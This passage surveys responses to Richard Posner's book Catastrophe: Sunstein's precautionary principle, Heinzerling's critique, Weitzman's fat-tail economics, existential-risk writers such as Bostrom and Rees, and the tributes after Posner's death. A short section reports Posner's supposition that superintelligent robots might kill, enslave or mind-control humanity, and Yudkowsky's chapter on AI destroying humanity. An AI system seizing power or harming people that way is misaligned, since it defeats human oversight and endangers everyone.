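Sunstein had seen this difficulty in the review-essay. If nations could eliminate the catastrophic risks of warming by each paying $2 million into a fund, he thought they obviously should. If it would take a 50 percent cut in living standards worldwide, maximin would still require the cut, but he doubted that this was reasonable. Before accepting costs on that scale, he would want evidence that the probability of catastrophe was "not-so-low." That seems sensible, but it brings probabilities back into a rule meant for cases where they are unknown. So for expensive precautions, Sunstein's regulator has to ask roughly the same question Posner asked.

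Posner and Sunstein also agreed more about the precautionary principle than their terminology suggests. Posner dismissed the original version but thought a sensible one was just cost-benefit analysis with some risk aversion, which adds a margin of safety against especially worrying dangers. Sunstein likewise wanted a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability, while also considering cost, the burden on poor countries and any new catastrophic risks the precautions might create.

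The 2006 article pairs this principle with one for irreversible harms. Sunstein argued that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. He had quoted the same reasoning from *Catastrophe* the year before. Economists had used it for environmental decisions since the 1970s, so Posner's contribution was to apply it to climate change.

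Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) brought this work to general readers. Its main cases are terrorism and climate change, and much of it concerns why the United States reacted so strongly to terrorism and so weakly to climate change. Sunstein also compares the Kyoto Protocol with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected large benefits at a modest cost. Most of the book's worst cases would leave humanity alive, and Sunstein writes more about how people and governments respond to frightening possibilities than about extinction.

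The two books also differ on the mistake people usually make. Posner emphasized neglect. Sunstein had written in the review-essay that people are prone to "both hysteria and neglect," and the contrast between terrorism and climate change in his later book shows why he wanted a theory that covered both. Such a theory fits better with the psychological research that Wiener and Parson had used against Posner.

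### Heinzerling's objection

Heinzerling, whose book Sunstein had reviewed alongside Posner's, wrote about *Catastrophe* in *The Accidental Environmentalist*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. According to a summary in the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), she welcomed Posner's call for immediate action on climate change and thought it put him comfortably within mainstream environmentalism. She also thought he had shown that cost-benefit analysis fails for catastrophes because the probabilities are unknowable, the benefits are incalculable, and people disagree about how much the future matters. In her view, the same problems affect decisions about radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and even ordinary air and water pollution.

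She was disappointed that Posner kept the method anyway and tried to fix it. She suggested that one could split his book into a very fine book on catastrophic risks and the limits of fashionable analysis, and a poor one in which he clings to the analysis the first has undermined.

Sunstein's review-essay contains a reply to part of this. He observed that Ackerman and Heinzerling see cost-benefit analysis as an excuse for not regulating, while Posner used it to argue for aggressive controls. If a founder of law and economics can use the method to reach that conclusion, the method does not always favor doing nothing. But Heinzerling had a different complaint about the book, which was that she doubted Posner's numbers could support his conclusions, whether or not those conclusions favored regulation.

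She has a strong case on climate change. Posner offered no formal cost-benefit analysis of his emissions tax, and his argument for it depends on the value of keeping options open and on hopes for new technology. Her objection is much weaker for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the odds. Posner himself accepted that the conventional method needed changes. The announcement of his March 2005 seminar at Resources for the Future gave its subject as how analysts must modify the method for catastrophes.

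### Wiener on learning from experience

Wiener, who had reviewed *Catastrophe* in 2005, later offered a different reason for precaution. In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it, but they can learn from experience to cooperate. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) describes a second problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes because they are so rare. A society cannot learn by trial and error from an event it has never seen and might not survive.

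Wiener differs significantly from Sunstein in arguing that this inability to learn is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty is. Regulators are uncertain about many new products, but they can often watch what happens and correct their mistakes. By Wiener's reasoning, even a catastrophe with well-known odds, such as a large asteroid strike, calls for precaution, because nobody will get useful practice in dealing with one.

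Wiener also suggested that these risks reverse the usual disagreement between experts and the public. The public tends to worry more than experts do after a memorable disaster, but experts worry more about rare catastrophes. This supports Posner's claim about neglect by explaining how people can overreact to terrorism and ignore asteroids. Wiener repeated his earlier warning that precautions can cause catastrophes of their own.

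### Weitzman and the fat tail

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took up Posner's problem, using much more mathematics, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He quotes Posner's definition of a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before, and Posner's remark that low and unknown probabilities "baffle efforts at responding rationally." Weitzman then asks what a rational response would be under expected utility theory, which weights the well-being people would have in each outcome by that outcome's probability.

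His answer depends on the shape of the probability distribution. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the odds fall so fast as outcomes grow more extreme that an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme ones. The odds fall more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman showed that limited data tend to produce fat tails. Scientists can learn a good deal about ordinary outcomes from observation, but extreme outcomes are so rare that their odds remain uncertain even after careful study of the record.

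If people are also averse to risk, and nothing limits how bad the outcome could be, the amount of consumption they should give up now for one extra sure unit in the future becomes infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst must put a value on avoiding the end of civilization, something like the value of a statistical life on a vastly larger scale, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. In one of Weitzman's examples, with a high value for survival, people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

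He illustrated the problem with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A standard formula for it is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g),

where 1.2°C is the warming without any feedbacks and *g* measures how strongly feedbacks amplify it. Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and found about a 5 percent chance that *S* exceeds 7°C, which corresponds to a *g* of about 0.828. He then added 0.067 for the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release from soils and other natural stores. That raises *g* to 0.895 and *S* to 11.5°C. The same step turns a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C into a 1 percent chance of more than 22.6°C. He rounded these figures down to 10°C and 20°C and called them "wildly uncertain." They now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that sensitivity, without those extra releases, was very likely between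 2°C and 5°C.

Posner had refused to put a probability on abrupt warming. Weitzman thought that even a crude estimate was better than treating the worst outcomes as impossible. He also arrived at a kind of precautionary principle. Sunstein had changed the decision rule to get a similar result, but Weitzman did not need maximin, because in his model ordinary expected utility theory already gives great weight to unknown extremes.

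Weitzman thanked both Posner and Sunstein for comments. He cited their books, along with Parson's review, for a list of possible catastrophes that includes strangelets, pandemics and runaway computer systems. But he did not adopt Posner's $600 trillion figure or his inverse cost-benefit analysis, and he made his own ranking of the dangers. He considered climate change much more worrying than asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike. He estimated that 20°C of warming within two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a once-in-100-million-years impact in the same period, though the ratio is 5,000 if the chance of such warming is 1 percent.

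## How writers on existential risk and AI used the book

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, two years before *Catastrophe* appeared, so he did not get the idea from Posner's book.

If an asteroid destroyed every city and government on Earth and the survivors needed a thousand years to rebuild, Posner would call the risk catastrophic, because civilization would have ended. It would not be existential in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would neither die out nor permanently lose its potential.

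The two definitions also treat probability differently. Posner's covers only risks whose probability is very low or unknown. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) sort risks by how many people they would affect and how badly, and treat likelihood separately. An existential risk can therefore be quite probable, as some researchers think the danger from AI is.

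The deeper disagreement is about future people. Posner added 6 billion future lives to the 6 billion people then alive. But the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If it held 6 billion people at a time, each living for a century, 60 quadrillion people would live in that period. At Posner's $50,000 a life, with no discounting, the loss of those lives would come to $3 sextillion, 5 million times his total of $600 trillion.

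With that figure, the expected loss from Posner's collider rises from $500 million over ten years to $2.5 quadrillion, and no plausible value for the research could outweigh it. Bostrom and Ćirković note that on many moral theories that add up well-being, doing the most expected good in practice means minimizing existential risk, but they admit that this depends heavily on how much weight future lives get. Posner's smaller number has the advantage of letting other goods outweigh tiny risks of extinction, but he had no principled reason for stopping at 6 billion.

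### Posner and Rees

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Hour* in 2003, a year before Posner's book. People had discussed human extinction long before either book appeared. Torres (2026) recounts in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that Western thinkers began to accept in the nineteenth century that humanity could disappear for good, and that the discovery of the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s convinced physicists that the Earth would one day be uninhabitable. In 1903, H. G. Wells lectured in London on comets, plagues and other possible ends of the human race.

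Rees and Posner discussed many of the same risks, including asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and engineered germs. Rees also worried about nuclear war, which is not among Posner's four main cases. Rees wrote as a scientist warning about the uses of science, while Posner was an outsider to science who doubted that scientists could regulate themselves.

Rees's best-known estimate is that our present civilization has no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. Civilization could collapse and leave many people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower, perhaps much lower. The subtitle of the British edition, which asks whether the human race will survive the twenty-first century, makes it easier to misread the estimate as a forecast of extinction.

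Rees's 50 percent chance of collapse, spread evenly over the century, is about 0.7 percent a year, hundreds of thousands of times Posner's odds for a ten-kilometer asteroid. The gap exists mainly because Rees was judging all threats together, including those people create. His figure is a personal judgment, and a government could not use it to set a budget because it combines disasters that differ in costs and remedies. Posner's figures are more useful for that purpose, at least for asteroids.

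Rees and Posner also differed on remedies. Rees discussed slowing some kinds of research, making science and society more open to scrutiny, and settling space so that a disaster on Earth would not kill everyone. Posner preferred taxes, courts and regulatory agencies, and was more willing to give up some liberty. In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Rees later asked whether society could protect itself "without having to sacrifice its diversity and individualism," but did not answer the question.

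### Global Catastrophic Risks

Rees wrote the foreword to that volume, and Posner contributed a chapter on public policy. Bostrom and Ćirković conceived the project in 2004, while Ćirković was visiting Oxford. They thank the philosopher John Leslie, who wrote *The End of the World* (1996), for stimulating their interest in extreme risks many years earlier. Their interest therefore predates *Catastrophe*, though they thought well enough of Posner to include him.

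The editors chose a wider subject than either Posner's book or Bostrom's 2002 paper. They defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage to human well-being around the world. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, but one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion would not. They left the threshold between those figures vague. The 1918 influenza meets their definition, although Posner had thought it too small for his book.

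Posner's *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) also begins with smaller disasters. He returns to the 2004 tsunami and adds the 2005 New Orleans flood, which killed about 1/250 as many people but still caused an enormous loss. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the flood's probability at 0.33 percent a year, or almost 10 percent over thirty years, so the risk was neither unknown nor especially low.

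That example fits Posner's explanation of political neglect very well. A politician who ignored the flood defenses during ten years in office would have had about a 97 percent chance of leaving before a flood. But the flood threatened only one city, so the example fits his definition of a catastrophe poorly.

Posner then turned to asteroids. The one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was only about 200 feet across, but he thought it might have killed millions of people if it had exploded over a major city, and that a much larger one could kill everybody. He found it odd that people do not usually call such events environmental catastrophes, since a large impact would abruptly change the climate.

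In a review of the volume for *Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009) summarizes the chapter as a cost-benefit argument that society should try much harder to reduce these risks, even if it puts a very low dollar value on humanity's survival. Posner had defended valuing each life at $50,000 on the same grounds.

Rees uses similar reasoning in the foreword. He writes that people worry about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, yet most were in denial about nuclear war. If they multiplied probability by consequences, as they do when they buy insurance, they would pay more attention to some of the scenarios in the book he is introducing. He never mentions Posner, and the calculation is standard, so the resemblance is not evidence that he took it from *Catastrophe*. He is also warier of discounting than Posner, and writes that history will judge his contemporaries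 harshly if they discount too heavily what might happen when their grandchildren grow old.

The other contributors gave Posner's main examples a mixed reception. Baum reports that the chapter on climate change judges it unlikely to become a global catastrophe soon, though too uncertain to rule out. In the chapter on high-energy physics, the physicist Frank Wilczek finds no credible risk in accelerator experiments. Posner might have considered him an interested party because he had helped write Brookhaven's assessment of the danger, though few people were better able to judge the physics.

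Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, contributed a chapter on how the collapse of society could turn a smaller disaster into a much larger one. This possibility matters for Posner's two-kilometer asteroid, which he assumed humanity would survive. If one such impact in ten set off a collapse that nobody survived, the yearly odds of extinction from these asteroids would be 1 in 2.5 million, at least twenty times the odds from ten-kilometer asteroids. Because Posner treated the two cases separately, his analysis could hide most of the extinction risk from asteroids.

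Peter Taylor, of the insurance market Lloyd's, describes another way of handling unknown odds. Underwriters estimate the expected claims, then charge extra if they are unsure of the estimate. A saying in catastrophe reinsurance is that they should never price a risk as though the chance of a total loss were below 1 in 100 a year. That rule doesn't work for extinction, because the premium on a $600 trillion loss would be at least $6 trillion a year and nobody would be left to collect on the policy. But charging for uncertainty takes into account how well scientists know the true odds, which Posner's method does not. Dividing spending by loss gives the same implied probability whether they know the odds well or hardly at all.

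The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about totalitarian governments that might last indefinitely. A permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Baum notes that Caplan links the durability of such regimes to the globalization of politics, for instance through a more powerful United Nations. The international agencies Posner wanted fall far short of a world government, but Wiener's warning about precautions that cause new catastrophes applies to them too.

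Baum lists *Catastrophe* among the earlier works on global catastrophic risk, along with Leslie's and Rees's books, Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Baum cites Posner's book only as part of the new field's literature and takes no argument from it.

### Superintelligent machines

In *Catastrophe*, Posner imagined that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us," in a passage Rosen quotes. The robots might use mind control to make revolt impossible, as in the film *The Matrix*. But Parson explains that Posner set the danger aside because he thought it was decades away.

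Posner's own method gives little support for waiting. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss of $600 trillion thirty years away is equivalent to about $247 trillion today. If superintelligent machines had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing that loss, the expected cost would be about $25 billion, more than 6,000 times NASA's annual spending on mapping asteroids at the time. If growing risks leave time to prepare, as he thought, that is a reason to start early. He could have replied that nobody in 2004 knew what to spend the money on. That would have been a better reason to wait than the risk being far off, but there would still have been a case for paying people to find out.

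In January 2005, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that Posner did a very good job of showing that people do too little about improbable disasters, but he was disappointed that AI got so little attention. He guessed that Posner saw little use for law and economics in dealing with AI, a mostly engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

The guess is plausible, but Posner did not avoid other technical subjects. He wrote many pages on particle physics, and his federal review board could have examined AI projects as easily as colliders. Parson's explanation fits better, because Posner also set aside self-replicating nanomachines as a distant danger. He seems to have understood that technology only loosely. McCluskey could not find the basis for the book's remark that primitive nanotech assemblers already existed.

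As of late 2026, Posner's assumption looks like a reasonable forecast but a poor reason for delay. More than two decades have passed, and AI systems are proving famous theorems and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while the methods for keeping them under control remain imperfect.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* includes a chapter on AI by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Baum's summary, AI might eventually destroy humanity or, if it were "Friendly," protect it from every other global catastrophe. The second possibility complicates any calculation in Posner's style, because delaying AI would reduce one risk but prolong exposure to the others. An analyst would have to weigh the risks together. Baum welcomed the chapter because research on the subject lacked strong institutional support, and he warned that ignoring such hard-to-estimate risks might be dangerous.

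McCluskey's post is also a rare early case of a writer interested in existential risk engaging with Posner's reasoning in detail. He agreed that catastrophic risks were neglected but thought Posner's remedies did little to fix the bad incentives behind the neglect. The remedy that came closest was a proposed center for assessing catastrophic risks, which would at least have a reason to persuade people that the risks were real, since it would need to justify its own existence.

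McCluskey preferred prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Posner had criticized the idea, attacking the use of markets to predict particular terrorist attacks. McCluskey thought Posner had ignored better uses, such as predicting whether the invasion of Iraq would raise or lower deaths from terrorism over many years, and he referred readers to Hanson's arguments for the markets. Posner also claimed that scientists need no financial incentive to give honest forecasts, although he complained elsewhere in the book that they dismiss the dangers of their own research.

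A prediction market could in principle supply the independent probability estimates that Posner's method needs. It would work much better for a pandemic or a terrorist attack than for human extinction, because a trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect the winnings.

McCluskey also objected to Posner's treatment of government. He argued that many small governments give people a choice, while a single central one has the faults of a monopoly. He defended firm rules for civil liberties against Posner's preference for weighing each case. Perfectly rational officials could perhaps weigh cases well, but real ones make mistakes, and McCluskey thought governments often restrict liberty to increase their own power. His point about mistakes is hard for Posner to dismiss, since much of *Catastrophe* is about how badly people reason.

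### The tributes of November 2026

When Posner died in November 2026, the tributes focused on his contributions to law. In the University of Chicago Law School's *The Many Sides of Richard Posner* (2026), his colleagues recall his economics, his love of literature and his cat, but not *Catastrophe*. The Associated Press obituary, which ABC News (2026) published as *Richard Posner, prolific legal scholar and outspoken appeals court judge*, does not mention the book either.

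Other writers chose different books. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Judge Richard Posner, RIP*, praised *Economic Analysis of Law*, *Sex and Reason*, *Law and Literature* and two books on judging, and said he could extend the list almost endlessly. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2026), in *Richard Posner, R.I.P.*, credited Posner's books on public intellectuals and the 2008 financial crisis with shaping two of his own.

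These omissions are weak evidence about the book's influence. Posner wrote more than 50 books, according to the *New York Times* obituary excerpted in Outside the Beltway's *Judge Richard A. Posner, 1939-2026* (2026), and the people who remembered him were mostly lawyers who knew him for other work.

Sunstein's silence is more surprising, because he had reviewed *Catastrophe* and developed a principle that he thought the book pointed toward. *On Richard Posner* (Sunstein 2026) is mainly about Posner's character and their years together in Chicago. Sunstein recalls how fiercely Posner attacked behavioral economics at a workshop in the 1990s, and how Posner later wrote to say that he had become much more enthusiastic about it and had revised his textbook accordingly. Sunstein does not mention that *Catastrophe* had already moved toward behavioral economics.
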